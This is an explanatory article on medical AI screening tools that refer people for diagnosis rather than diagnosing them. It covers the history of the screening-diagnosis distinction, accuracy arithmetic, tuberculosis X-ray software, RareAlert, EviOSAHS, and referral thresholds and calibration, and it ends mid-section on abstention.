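# Medical AI screening tools that refer people for diagnosis instead of diagnosing them

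## What is a referral-first screening tool?

A referral-first screening tool is medical software that takes an image, a recording or a set of answers and reports whether a person should see a clinician. It does not make a diagnosis, so a later examination is needed to confirm or rule out the disease. Researchers have built tools of this kind for eye disease in people with diabetes, for sleep apnoea, and for rare diseases at a first visit to the doctor. The term "referral-first" describes a design rather than a legal category, and regulators classify the same products by other criteria.

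Screening means testing people not known to have a disease, to find those who need a diagnostic examination. Triage means sorting people or cases by how soon they should be seen and by whom. Diagnosis determines whether a particular person has a particular disease, and treatment follows from it. A photograph of the retina can be used for all three. A pharmacy is screening when it photographs the retina of a customer who has no complaints. A hospital is doing triage when it uses the photograph to choose which of two hundred waiting patients the eye specialist sees on Monday. The specialist is making a diagnosis when they read the photograph alongside an examination of the eye and write down what is wrong.

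### Where the separation comes from

The rule that a screening test should not diagnose is about seventy-five years old, and it arose in large part from a shortage of doctors' time. *The Emergence of the Concept of Screening for Disease* (Reiser, 1978) reports that about 200,000 American physicians served 175 million people in the early 1950s. Excluding specialist practice, they had some 300 million working hours a year, and a one-hour check-up for everybody would have used more than half of them. Public health agencies had a cheaper method. They already ran mass chest X-rays for tuberculosis and blood tests for syphilis, and in the late 1940s they began to combine such tests into a single session, called "multiphasic screening", which technicians could usually complete in under an hour.

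Many doctors disliked the screening. An editorial in the *North Carolina Medical Journal* called it a "glorified medical production line", and others complained that a government agency had come between them and their patients. The promoters insisted that screening gave suggestive findings and was no substitute for a visit to the doctor. The distinction between screening and diagnosis seems to have protected doctors' professional territory as well as patients.

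The Commission on Chronic Illness, an American body, distinguished screening from diagnosis at a conference in 1951. It defined screening as the "presumptive identification of unrecognized disease or defect" using tests that staff can apply rapidly. These tests sort apparently well people who probably have a disease from those who probably do not. Referral-first design rests on the definition's next two sentences: "A screening test is not intended to be diagnostic", and "Persons with positive or suspicious findings must be referred to their physicians" for diagnosis and any necessary treatment.

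The wording reached a wider readership through Wilson and Jungner (1968), *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a monograph that the World Health Organization (WHO) commissioned from a British medical officer and a Swedish clinical chemist. They quoted and adopted the definition, which was by then seventeen years old. In the same year, Ayers, Hochberg and Caceres of the US Public Health Service presented work built on the same definition to the American Hospital Association.

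Wilson and Jungner noted that a screening test may in fact be diagnostic, "though not necessarily so intended", and gave the example of a gynaecological examination, provided the doctor does it quickly. Calling a test "not diagnostic" therefore describes its purpose. A test can be good enough to diagnose and still count as screening if the people running it use it to choose whom to examine. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer who prints "this is not a diagnosis" on a result has stated the test's purpose but not how often its results are wrong.

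They also comment that the definition includes people who have symptoms, as long as nobody has recognised the disease causing them. This considerably widens the range of tools that count as screening, because several of the newer AI tools test people who have already seen a doctor about symptoms.

One of Wilson and Jungner's ten principles for early detection is that facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available. They considered the ability to treat the condition perhaps the most important criterion. They also cited a warning from American papers of 1949 to 1952 that, without provision for diagnosis, follow-up and treatment, looking for cases would "inevitably fall into disrepute". A program that flags people but leaves them to arrange their own follow-up does not meet the 1951 definition, even if it avoids calling its results diagnoses.

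Descriptions of screening have since shifted from probable disease towards risk. In WHO's *Screening programmes* (2020), the purpose of screening is to find people "at higher risk of a health problem or a condition" in an apparently healthy population, so that they can be treated early. This suits software that calculates a risk score for each person, although someone must still choose a cutoff before anyone can act on the score.

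### How to measure whether such a test works

To judge a screening test, researchers need to know who really has the disease, which means giving everyone in the study the definitive examination as well. Each person then falls into one of four groups. Wilson and Jungner illustrate this with anaemia. The aim is to find women whose haemoglobin is 10 grams or less per 100 millilitres of blood. Because the quick test makes errors, the screeners set their cut-off higher, at 12 grams, and flag everyone below it. Among 100 women, 20 of whom are anaemic, the result looks like this:

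| | Anaemic | Not anaemic |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 10 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 70 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 19 of 20, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag, here 70 of 80, or 88%. Both are calculated down the columns of the table and require knowing who has the disease, which nobody knows on the day of the test.

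For a woman who has received her result, the rows of the table show how likely it is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 19 of 29, or 66%. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not have it, here 70 of 71, or 99%. Both values change with prevalence, the share of the tested population that has the disease, so a predictive value measured at one clinic may be badly wrong for another even if both use the same software.

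Lowering the cut-off from 12 grams to 10 reduces the number of healthy women flagged from 10 to 2, but the test then finds only 15 of the 20 anaemic women instead of 19. The blood test itself is unchanged, and the choice of cut-off determines how many errors of each kind it makes.

### One person's way through the tool

A man with diabetes visits his family doctor. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina (diabetic retinopathy), and he may lose sight before he notices anything. A nurse photographs the back of each eye. The software first checks whether the photographs are usable, since a blurred or dark picture can hide the damage, and the nurse retakes any that fail.

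The software then calculates a risk score, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and compares it with a referral threshold that the developers or the clinic set beforehand. If the threshold is 0.40, the man's score is above it, and the software displays a message that an eye specialist should examine him. During the handover, someone has to book the appointment, send the photographs and make sure he knows why he is going. No one makes a diagnosis until the specialist carries out the confirmatory examination, the test or clinical assessment that establishes or rules out the disease after a referral. The man may well turn out to have healthy eyes, and a screening programme has to expect a good number of such visits.

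He could have received one of two other results. A score under 0.40 would have produced the message "no referral now". The message includes "now" because the software misses some disease and healthy eyes can deteriorate. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026), which describes a retinal system with a first stage on a local device and a second in the cloud, therefore recommends routine rescreening for people the system does not refer.

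The remaining result is "could not be assessed", which the tool gives when a photograph is still unusable after repeated attempts or the software is too uncertain. This is called abstention. The tool returns no classification, and staff repeat the test or pass the case to a person. The cascade paper recommends human review of low-quality or uncertain images, with referral as the fallback when image quality or the model's confidence is inadequate.

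How researchers count ungradable images changes the published accuracy. *Design and Validation of a Responsible Artificial Intelligence-based System for the Referral* (2025), another retinal study, reported a specificity of 96% and a negative predictive value of 99% after the researchers removed these images. Specificity was 86% and negative predictive value was 95% in a further experiment, which differed mainly in counting the ungradable images as referrals. The second experiment is probably the better guide to a clinic's workload, because a clinic cannot exclude patients whose images are ungradable.

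### Three properties that are easy to confuse

People who call a tool "only screening" may mean that its output names no disease, that a clinician makes the next decision, or that somebody checks the people it does not flag, and any of these can be true without the others.

A referral from a screening tool is not a diagnosis, even when it points to a particular disease. If the tool looks for only one condition, a referral implies that the person may have it, even if the message doesn't name it. For example, a man sent to an eye specialist knows roughly what the software found. If the tool covers thousands of conditions with one score, the score doesn't show which one the person might have.

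Whether a clinician acts next depends on where the tool is used in the care process, not on how its output is worded. *SKINOPATHY AI* (2026) describes a smartphone application for eye screening that its developers position as a consumer product for "self-triage". Every output is labelled non-diagnostic and the guidance leans towards recommending a clinical evaluation, but the user decides what to do. Conversely, a tool could name a disease and still leave every decision to a clinician, for example by writing "suspected pneumonia" beside a chest X-ray for a radiologist who reads every film anyway.

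Whether a clinician reviews negative results is the easiest property to overlook, because descriptions of clinical oversight tend to focus on the people who were flagged. In the retinal cascade, the first stage can end an assessment on the local device. When the researchers tested the cascade on a public set of retinal photographs, this stage stopped 3 of the 298 cases that needed referral. An eye specialist who reviewed every referral would not see those three. A tool performs autonomous clearance when a negative result ends a person's assessment and no clinician reviews the case, even if the tool names no disease and sends every positive to a doctor.

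### RareAlert: a warning with no disease attached

Two research systems from 2026 combine these properties differently, though their developers present both as screening, not diagnosis. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first visit to a doctor by someone who may have one of more than 7,000 rare diseases. At that visit, the doctor has the patient's age, sex, medical history and physical examination, and early symptoms often resemble those of common illnesses. If the doctor does not think of a rare disease, nobody orders the tests that would find it.

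The researchers gave this first-visit information to ten large language models (AI systems that process and generate text), and each model returned a risk score from 0 to 100 with an explanation. A statistical model combined the ten scores into one estimate. The researchers trained a single small language model to reproduce that estimate, so that a clinic could run it on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

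RareAlert classifies each case as high or low risk and outputs a risk score, the features of the case that contributed most to it, and a written explanation. It does not identify the rare disease or its category, or recommend a particular test. The doctor decides whether to investigate further or refer. A clinician also sees the patients classed as low risk, because they are already in the consulting room, but that does not mean the clinician will look again for a rare disease after a reassuring score.

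On cases held back from training, the tool had a sensitivity of 77.8% and a specificity of 93.5%. It therefore missed more than one in five people with a rare disease, which is a lot for a tool its developers want to apply to every patient at every first visit. The positive predictive value was 81.8%, but it would be lower in an ordinary surgery, where rare diseases make up far less than the roughly one quarter of cases they did in the dataset. The researchers searched published case reports for their rare diseases and took additional cases from hospital records, so some of the model's measured accuracy may come from telling the two kinds of document apart.

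Chen and colleagues tested RareAlert only on past cases and say that prospective studies are needed to show how such alerts affect doctors and patients. They are also developing modules for diagnostic reasoning about the people RareAlert flags. With those modules, the product might well name diseases, but RareAlert's score would be the same.

### EviOSAHS: a yes or no before the sleep study

In obstructive sleep apnoea, the upper airway repeatedly narrows or closes during sleep. The reference test, polysomnography, records sleep and breathing overnight, and is slow and expensive. *Structured Visual Evidence Decomposition for Evidence-Grounded Multimodal Screening of Obstructive Sleep Apnea-Hypopnea* (Zhan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents EviOSAHS, a tool built to help sort patients before that test.

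In EviOSAHS, a model that can process images receives a photograph of the face and seven fixed questions, on the neck, chin, mouth, facial fat, lower jaw, midface and nose. Its instructions forbid diagnosis at this stage. A language model turns each answer into an "evidence card", which records whether the feature supports or opposes a suspicion of sleep apnoea and how strongly. A language model then combines the seven cards with the patient's age, weight, neck measurement and medical history, and returns yes or no. The result goes to a clinician, who can inspect the cards, and the diagnosis comes from a sleep study. Both EviOSAHS and RareAlert leave the next decision to a clinician, but only EviOSAHS names the disease it suspects. The cards make its answer easier to question, although the researchers acknowledge that experts have not confirmed the anatomical observations on them.

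Zhan and colleagues tested the tool on 642 people being evaluated for suspected sleep-related breathing disorders, of whom 584 had sleep apnoea and 58 did not. By the definitions above, this is closer to triage than to screening, and they call the tool a triage assistant. It flagged 554 of the 584 people with sleep apnoea, a sensitivity of about 95%. They do not report specificity, but it can be calculated from their other figures. An accuracy of 88.47% means 568 correct answers, and subtracting the 554 leaves 14. The tool therefore correctly left 14 of the 58 people without sleep apnoea unflagged, a specificity of 24%. Flagging everyone would have given a higher accuracy, 91%.

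Asking seven separate questions about the face, instead of extracting everything at once, raised sensitivity by 23 percentage points. But in a group where nine in ten people are ill, almost any change that makes a "yes" answer more likely will look like an improvement. Shuffling the photographs as a control changed overall accuracy and sensitivity only slightly but flipped 63 individual results, which leaves some doubt about how much the faces contributed.

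The researchers ask for clinicians to review the tool's output in general, but describe no separate check for people it does not flag. By the same calculation, the tool did not flag 44 people, and 30 of them had sleep apnoea. A clinic that cancelled sleep studies for unflagged people would be wrong about two times in three.

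## Why refer people for diagnosis instead of letting the tool diagnose?

Software that calculates a risk score could display "you have tuberculosis" as easily as "see a doctor". Developers and health agencies have four main reasons to prefer the second message: few of the people tested are ill, the tool lacks information needed for a diagnosis, a missed disease and a false alarm do unequal harm, and someone has to be responsible for the treatment. The low-prevalence argument is mostly arithmetic and hard to dispute, but the responsibility argument is weaker than it looks.

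### Most alarms are false when few people are ill

Suppose that a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) have the disease. It flags 90 of the 100 ill people and misses 10. It also flags 30% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 2,970. In total, it flags 3,060 people, of whom 90 are ill, so the positive predictive value is 2.9%.

If the tool told everyone it flagged that they had the condition, it would be wrong about 97 of every 100. Referring them for diagnosis is easier to defend, because a flagged person's risk has roughly tripled, from 1% to 2.9%, while an unflagged person's has fallen to 0.14%. That difference is a reasonable basis for choosing whom to examine first.

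With Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and p for prevalence, the general formula is:

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

When few of the people screened are ill, false positives far outnumber true positives. Raising the sensitivity hardly increases the predictive value, which would be only 3.3% even if the tool found all 100 ill people.

Suppose the 3,060 flagged people then take a confirmatory test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It would detect 81 of the 90 ill people and wrongly diagnose about 30 of the 2,970 healthy ones.

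| | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who takes the test | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| People the tool flags | 90 | 2,970 | 2.9% |
| People who then test positive on the confirmatory test | 81 | about 30 | 73% |

For two tests in sequence, where only people positive on the first take the second, the formulas are:

Combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

Combined specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) = 1 − 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.997

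Putting these two values into the first formula gives the 73%. But each step added to a sequence can only lower the sensitivity. Here the tool missed 10 of the 100 ill people and the confirmatory test missed another 9, so 19 go home without a diagnosis.

If all 10,000 people took the confirmatory test directly, it would find 90 of the ill and wrongly diagnose 99 of the healthy. Screening them with the tool first avoids almost 7,000 confirmatory tests and about 69 false diagnoses, but it misses nine ill people whom the confirmatory test would have found. Whether the tool is worth using depends largely on what the confirmatory test costs.

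The formulas for two tests assume that the tests err independently. This means that healthy people whom the tool wrongly flags are no more likely than other healthy people to get a false positive on the second test, and that ill people whom the tool misses are no more likely than other ill people to be missed by the second test. Real tests often share a cause of error. For example, a person who has recovered from tuberculosis may have scarred lungs that look suspicious on an X-ray, and may still cough up bacterial DNA that a molecular test detects. If the confirmatory test's specificity among flagged people were 97% instead of 99%, false diagnoses would rise from 30 to 89 and the predictive value would fall from 73% to 48%. Shared misses are less of a problem. If both tests miss the same faint cases, the second test misses fewer of the ill people whom the first one flagged, and the total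 missed is between 10 and 19.

The argument weakens as the disease becomes more common. With the same two tests:

| Prevalence | Predictive value of the tool alone | After both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 21% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 73% |
| 10% | 25% | 97% |
| 30% | 56% | 99% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, even two tests in sequence produce mostly false diagnoses, so a referral step does not make up for screening the wrong population. Programmes can also raise the prevalence among the people they test by choosing whom to test. AFMC's *Screening*, a chapter of a Canadian primer for medical students, gives the example of breast cancer screening, which concentrates on women from 50 to 75 although younger women and men also get the disease.

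### Chest X-ray software for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis screening is probably the clearest real example of this design. Software reads a chest X-ray and returns a score for how strongly it suggests tuberculosis of the lungs. People who score above a threshold are asked to cough up sputum, and a molecular test such as Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra checks it for the bacteria's DNA.

Since 2021, WHO has recommended that computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis "may be used in place of human readers" for screening and triage. The recommendation covers people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO recommends tuberculosis screening. It is conditional, and WHO rates the evidence as low certainty. WHO maintained the recommendation in a later guideline (2025). In June 2025 it approved six products after an independent evaluation, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided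 detection of TB* (2025), a copy of the announcement published by EATG, a patient organisation. The announcement adds that people who screen positive should have confirmatory testing before they start treatment, so the software does not replace the sputum test.

The accuracy that WHO wants from new screening tests of any kind stands in WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025). It sets three pairs of targets, for three ways of using a test:

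| Use of the test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Optimal sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| As the only screening test | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% |
| As one of two screening tests in sequence | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% |
| As a cheap, highly specific test for places that current tools do not reach | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% |

The minimum values apply to populations with a prevalence as low as 1%, and the optimal values to those with a prevalence as low as 0.25%. Both are based on a rule that about 5% of the people sent on for diagnosis should have tuberculosis. Researchers evaluated the diagnostic tests in groups with roughly that share of ill people, and WHO wants programmes to be able to interpret the results in the same way. In the worked example, 2.9% of the people referred have tuberculosis, so the tool would not be good enough as the only screening test. WHO's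 modelling found no hypothetical test that could meet the requirements at a prevalence of 0.1%, with either one or two screening steps.

WHO also models how many people with tuberculosis are lost at each step. When a new test is followed by an X-ray and then the diagnostic evaluation, 90 of every 100 people with tuberculosis remain after the first step, 72 after the second and 60 at the end. WHO accepts a final figure of 60, or 50 for the highly specific test. These numbers are low for an infectious disease, but the alternative is that nobody tests these people. About half of the tuberculosis that national surveys confirm is in people who report no symptoms and have little reason to visit a clinic.

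*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked in a field study in Uganda. The researchers screened 52,835 people aged 15 and over, with or without symptoms, in tents near health centres, markets and transport hubs. A program called qXR scored each X-ray from 0 to 1. About 83% of people scored below 0.1, and the researchers asked none of them for sputum. The cut-off was higher for the first five months. Of the 7,219 people with a valid sputum result, 382 (5.3%) were positive, which is very close to WHO's rule.

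Among people who scored 0.9 or more, at the top of the scale, 272 of 1,148 (23.7%) had a positive sputum test. If the software had diagnosed tuberculosis only at these scores, its diagnosis would still have conflicted with the sputum test about three times in four. A single sputum sample may have missed tuberculosis in some of these people, because the researchers did not also culture the bacteria, but missed cases are unlikely to account for all the conflicting results.

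The study's sensitivity figures are less certain than its counts. Sung and colleagues estimate that at the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, the software finds 79% of people with a positive sputum test, with a specificity of 95%. At a threshold of 0.1, it finds 90%, with a specificity of 84%. For both sensitivities, they assumed that one in a thousand of the untested low scorers would have tested positive. Because the untested group is so large, the sensitivity at 0.1 drops to 75% if the true figure is three in a thousand, which is the estimated national prevalence.

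### Accuracy measured in one group does not carry over to another

Sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a test, although the formulas hold them constant while the prevalence changes. Researchers often study a test in an enriched sample, which has more ill people or more suspicious cases than the population that will eventually use it. Both the ill and the healthy people in such a sample differ from those in the general population.

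In *Mind the Clinic-Community Gap*, Veeken, Schwalb and colleagues (2025) compared the accuracy of Xpert Ultra, the molecular sputum test, in clinics and in a community, using culture as the standard for who has tuberculosis. Its specificity was 95.6% in clinics, where patients have symptoms, and 99.4% in a Ugandan community where researchers tested adults regardless of symptoms. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the clinic figures imply 9.6 false diagnoses for every true one, and the community figures imply 1.4. Specificity may be higher in the community because fewer people there have had tuberculosis before, and because samples contaminate one another more often in busy clinics.

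Sensitivity, by contrast, was higher in clinics, at 90.9%, than among people in national surveys whose symptoms or X-ray suggested possible tuberculosis, at 82.5%. People found by a survey tend to have milder disease than people who feel ill enough to seek care, and milder disease is easier to miss. The community specificity for Xpert Ultra comes from one study, which cultured sputum only from people with a positive Xpert result, so Veeken and colleagues had to estimate part of the calculation.

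The choice of sample distorts the figures for X-ray software in the same direction. Three earlier evaluations of qXR reported specificities from under 50% to 62% at a sensitivity of 90%, compared with the 84% that Sung and colleagues found. The earlier studies counted only people with a sputum result, who in practice had symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. This lowered the specificity by leaving out healthy people with clear lungs, who are the easiest for the software to classify correctly. The lower figures may still be right for a clinic that has to choose among coughing patients, but they are a poor guide to how the software would perform when screening the general public in a market tent.

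An enriched sample can therefore make a test look better than it will be in the general population, but it can also make it look worse, at least on specificity. The predictive value nearly always looks better in the enriched sample, as with RareAlert. Referring people for diagnosis gives some protection when study figures are misleading. If the specificity turns out lower than expected, the immediate result is a queue for the confirmatory test, whereas a tool that diagnosed people itself would wrongly diagnose many of them.

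### Information the tool never sees

Some diagnoses depend on evidence that is not in the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gave an example when it refused to exempt certain radiology software from its review. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports the agency's observation that doctors do not routinely diagnose breast cancer from a screening mammogram alone and often need a biopsy, a sample of tissue. Without the biopsy, a doctor cannot tell for certain whether the software's alarm is true or false. Better software would not solve this if the mammogram does not contain the necessary evidence.

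Other diagnoses take time. AFMC points out that most patients need more than one high reading before a doctor can diagnose high blood pressure. The prostate specific antigen (PSA) test has a more serious problem, because the blood marker it measures can be high without cancer. When there is a cancer, the test can't distinguish a deadly one from one that grows too slowly to matter. Autopsies find prostate cancer in about 30% to 40% of men over fifty, while about 3% of men die of it. If a tool correctly diagnosed all of those cancers, the diagnosis would be useless to most of the men and possibly harmful. Referral alone doesn't solve this, because the follow-up biopsy may find a cancer that needs no treatment.

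A clinician can also consider the patient's history, whereas the Ugandan software read each X-ray without knowing anything else about the person. Of the people who scored 0.5 or more, 12% had been treated for tuberculosis before, compared with 0.6% of those who scored below 0.1. By asking about past treatment, a clinician can learn that the shadow on the film might be an old scar. The risk at a given score also depends on age and sex. Sung and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.47 in a man under 40 carried the same risk, about 2%, as a score of 0.89 in a woman of 40 or over.

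This part of the argument is easier to answer because developers can give the software the missing facts. When the Ugandan researchers set separate thresholds by age and sex, the estimated sensitivity rose from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity. The gain is modest, but someone only has to enter the patient's age and sex, which are already known. RareAlert and EviOSAHS already take medical history into account. The argument from missing information is therefore rather weak when the information is already in the patient's file, though it remains strong when someone must take a sample to get it.

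### A false alarm costs less than a missed case

In the worked example, the tool raises 2,970 false alarms to find 90 ill people. If each alarm led straight to treatment, no health service could justify it, since tuberculosis treatment means taking several drugs for months. If each alarm leads to a sputum test instead, most of the healthy people flagged lose an hour or a day and have some worry. A missed case can lead to severe illness or death, and to further infections. Because referral makes false alarms less harmful, designers can make the tool more sensitive so that it misses fewer cases.

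The argument for referral holds only when the confirmatory test is cheap and gentle, so it fits a sputum sample much better than a biopsy. AFMC lists regular electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) among the screening tests that doctors have given up, partly because the tests that follow a positive result can cause harm.

Even a cheap test becomes expensive when thousands of people need it. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Tondo, a district of Manila, that screened 14,739 people with X-ray software and found 633 cases of tuberculosis. The project started with a threshold of 25 to match its radiologists, who had been referring 35% of people. Referrals rose to 37.5% within two weeks, and staff raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later the software was referring 32.6% of people,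 and 4.9% of everyone screened had a positive sputum test. After staff raised the threshold to 32, referrals fell below 25% and the share of everyone screened who had a positive test fell to 4.2%.

If the people who came for screening stayed much the same, the last change caused the screening to miss about seven more cases per thousand people. The abstract's description of this as balancing sensitivity with feasibility is fair, but false alarms still did real harm, because some ill people went without a sputum test so that the project could cope with the healthy people it flagged.

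### Who answers for the treatment?

A diagnosis usually leads to treatment, and a clinician has to choose the drugs, watch for side effects and deal with the consequences if the diagnosis was wrong. According to WHO's *Tuberculosis*, molecular tests for tuberculosis can also quickly detect resistance to rifampicin, one of the main drugs against the disease. An X-ray score doesn't show which drugs will work, so a doctor couldn't choose the treatment from the score alone, even if it were perfectly accurate.

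But this argument may prove less than its supporters want. WHO describes the molecular tests as largely automated from loading the sample to generating the report, and doctors treat people based on that report. A machine therefore already makes the finding on which the diagnosis rests. People accept this because the finding is good evidence and a clinician takes responsibility for acting on it. A clinician could take responsibility for an X-ray program's diagnosis in the same way, but the evidence is too weak because of the earlier problems of prevalence and missing information.

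The responsibility argument is stronger when results are unclear. The lowest positive grade on Xpert Ultra is "trace", meaning a very small amount of bacterial DNA. *Prevalence of Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra Trace Call Results and Associated Risk Factors* describes X-ray screening events in Viet Nam where sputum testing found 185 positive people, 71 of them at trace level. Staff took a second sample from 61 of these people, and fewer than half (28) were positive again. In *Patient experiences of tuberculosis treatment deferral after a trace Xpert Ultra result*, researchers in Kampala told people at trace level that their result "does not provide a clear answer about whether or not you have tuberculosis". If software only reports a result, a person still has to decide whether to treat now or wait and test again, and be there when the patient comes back.

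Screening results can also affect who takes medicine, even when the program diagnoses no one. In WHO's scheme, a negative screening result effectively rules tuberculosis out, and staff can then refer the person for preventive drugs if they are eligible.

### Where the case for referral is weak

The case for referral is weakest where the image is nearly enough to make the diagnosis. An eye specialist checking for diabetic retinopathy examines much the same surface that the camera photographed. If the software reads the photograph about as well as the specialist does, a second look adds delay but little evidence, and both may have trouble with the same ambiguous spot. The disease is also fairly common among people with diabetes, so a positive result is more likely to be correct than it would be for a rare disease. Some retinal software already reports its result without a specialist's reading,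 though the patient may still need a specialist for treatment.

Where no service exists to confirm a screening result, it is usually better to build one before starting to screen than to let the tool diagnose. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), a review, says the value of these programmes depends on the capacity for confirmatory testing as well as on accuracy. Without that capacity, a referral worries people but cannot lead to a diagnosis. WHO's position is that confirmation comes before treatment. In the worked example, treating people on the tool's result alone would mean treating 33 healthy people for each ill one. A test that just met WHO's minimum for high specificity would reduce that to about three, but it would find only 60 of the 100 ill people. Some clinicians might accept those odds for a deadly disease in a remote place.

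The service also does not work for some people who have access to it. About one in ten of the Ugandans asked for sputum did not provide any. In March 2026, WHO recommended tongue swabs, which allow molecular testing of adults and adolescents who cannot produce sputum (WHO, 2026). The same announcement, which allAfrica carried at greater length, also recommends portable, battery-powered tests that give a result in under an hour and cost less than half as much as many existing molecular tests.

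Cheaper confirmatory tests strengthen the case for referral at first, because more of the people flagged can get an answer on the spot. If the price keeps falling, the X-ray software may become unnecessary. WHO already allows molecular tests as a first screening step, and Veeken and colleagues argue that testing whole communities this way would produce far fewer false diagnoses than the clinic figures suggest. WHO wants people who already have symptoms of tuberculosis to go directly to the diagnostic test, regardless of how the software would classify their X-ray.

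## How does the tool decide whom to refer and when not to decide?

Someone has to choose the referral threshold, and the tuberculosis project in Manila started with one that matched its radiologists' habits. Decision theory offers a simple formula for calculating the threshold from the harm each kind of error does. Producing scores that fit the formula is harder, as is recognizing the cases where no score can be trusted.

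### From the harm of each error to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a person has the disease, C_FP the cost of a needless referral (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a missed case (a false negative). "Cost" covers money, worry, pain and lost health. Referring the person is a mistake only if they are healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Sending them home is a mistake only if they are ill, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Referral is the better choice when

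p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

and rearranging this gives the referral threshold:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The referral threshold depends only on how many times worse a missed case is than a needless referral. If it is 50 times worse, the threshold is a 1/51 risk of illness, or about 2%. Among 51 people at exactly that risk, one is ill on average. Referring all of them causes 50 needless referrals, and referring none causes one missed case, which is equally bad.

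| How many times worse a missed case is | Refer above a risk of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 99 | 1% |

The formula can also be used to calculate the ratio of harms from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Any threshold implies such a ratio, even one that a clinic copied from the manual. The tool in the earlier example of 10,000 people flagged 33 healthy people for every ill one, so using it is better than referring nobody only if a missed case is more than 33 times as harmful as a needless referral.

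No experiment can measure the right ratio, and reasonable people differ over it. For software that reads breast cell samples, *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a sample to an expert or taking tissue. At the lower end a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary check, and at the upper end only about 2.3 times. Researchers therefore often calculate the benefit at many thresholds and let readers find their own. The usual measure is net benefit:

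Net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × threshold / (1 − threshold)

Here n is the number of people tested. At a threshold of 1/51, each false positive cancels one fiftieth of a true positive.

### Why the score has to be a real probability

A threshold of 2% makes sense only if about 2 in 100 of the people who score 2% are ill. A model is calibrated if its scores match the actual rates of illness in this way. Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well a model ranks ill people above healthy ones. A model can be excellent at one and poor at the other.

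Suppose developers train a model on eye photographs, half of which show disease, and a clinic then uses it where 1% of people are ill. If diseased eyes look the same in both settings, and healthy eyes do too, a person with a score of 50% has a real risk of 1%. A real risk of 2% corresponds to a score of about 67%. A clinic that took the scores literally and referred everyone above 2% would refer people whose real risk is as low as one in 5,000. The model still ranks people equally well, and adjusting the scores for the lower prevalence fixes the problem.

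The Ugandan tuberculosis scores need a different correction, because the same score meant a higher risk in younger men than in older women. With a single cut-off on the raw score, younger men must therefore be at higher risk than older women before they are referred. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of prediction models in heart surgery, notes that poor calibration reduces net benefit, so a model can be less useful than its ability to rank patients by risk suggests.

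To calibrate a model, developers compare its scores with known outcomes in people like those it will serve, then fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities of disease. This takes a lot of data when the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 1,000 people contains about ten who have the disease, too few to estimate risks near 2% precisely.

Thresholds also go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Google's mammography software at 12 London sites, where it did not affect anyone's care. The researchers had set its threshold using data from 2016. After about two weeks, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The software's ranking was as good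 as in the older data, but the threshold was wrong. The researchers reset it, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. With only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, the study was too small to show reliably how the change affected cancer detection.

### When there are not enough appointments

The formula doesn't limit the number of referrals, but clinics can handle only so many. Suppose that a threshold of 2% flags 150 people a week and the eye specialist can see 60. The clinic books the 60 people at highest risk, and the last of them has a risk of 6%. This raises the working threshold to 6%, which implies that a missed case is about 16 times as bad as a needless referral, even though the clinic's view of the harms hasn't changed. If the other 90 people have an average risk of 3.5%, about three of them are ill.

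The higher threshold is right given the shortage of appointments. Each appointment for a person with a 2% risk takes one from somebody with a 6% risk, and this loss should be counted as part of the harm of a needless referral. Keeping the threshold at 2% and booking everybody in order of arrival would make the people most likely to be ill wait longer. But a study that reports the tool's benefit at 2% overstates the benefit this clinic will get. In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers show how to calculate net benefit under such constraints. A health service can use the calculation to work out how much benefit extra appointments would bring. It can't learn this from a threshold that staff quietly raise whenever the clinic is full.

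### When the tool should not decide

The software can abstain when its probability is too unreliable to compare with a threshold. The photograph may be blurred or dark. Small changes to the model's calculation may produce different answers for the same clear photograph. Or the case may be unlike the training data, for example because the patient is a child or the clinic has bought a new camera.

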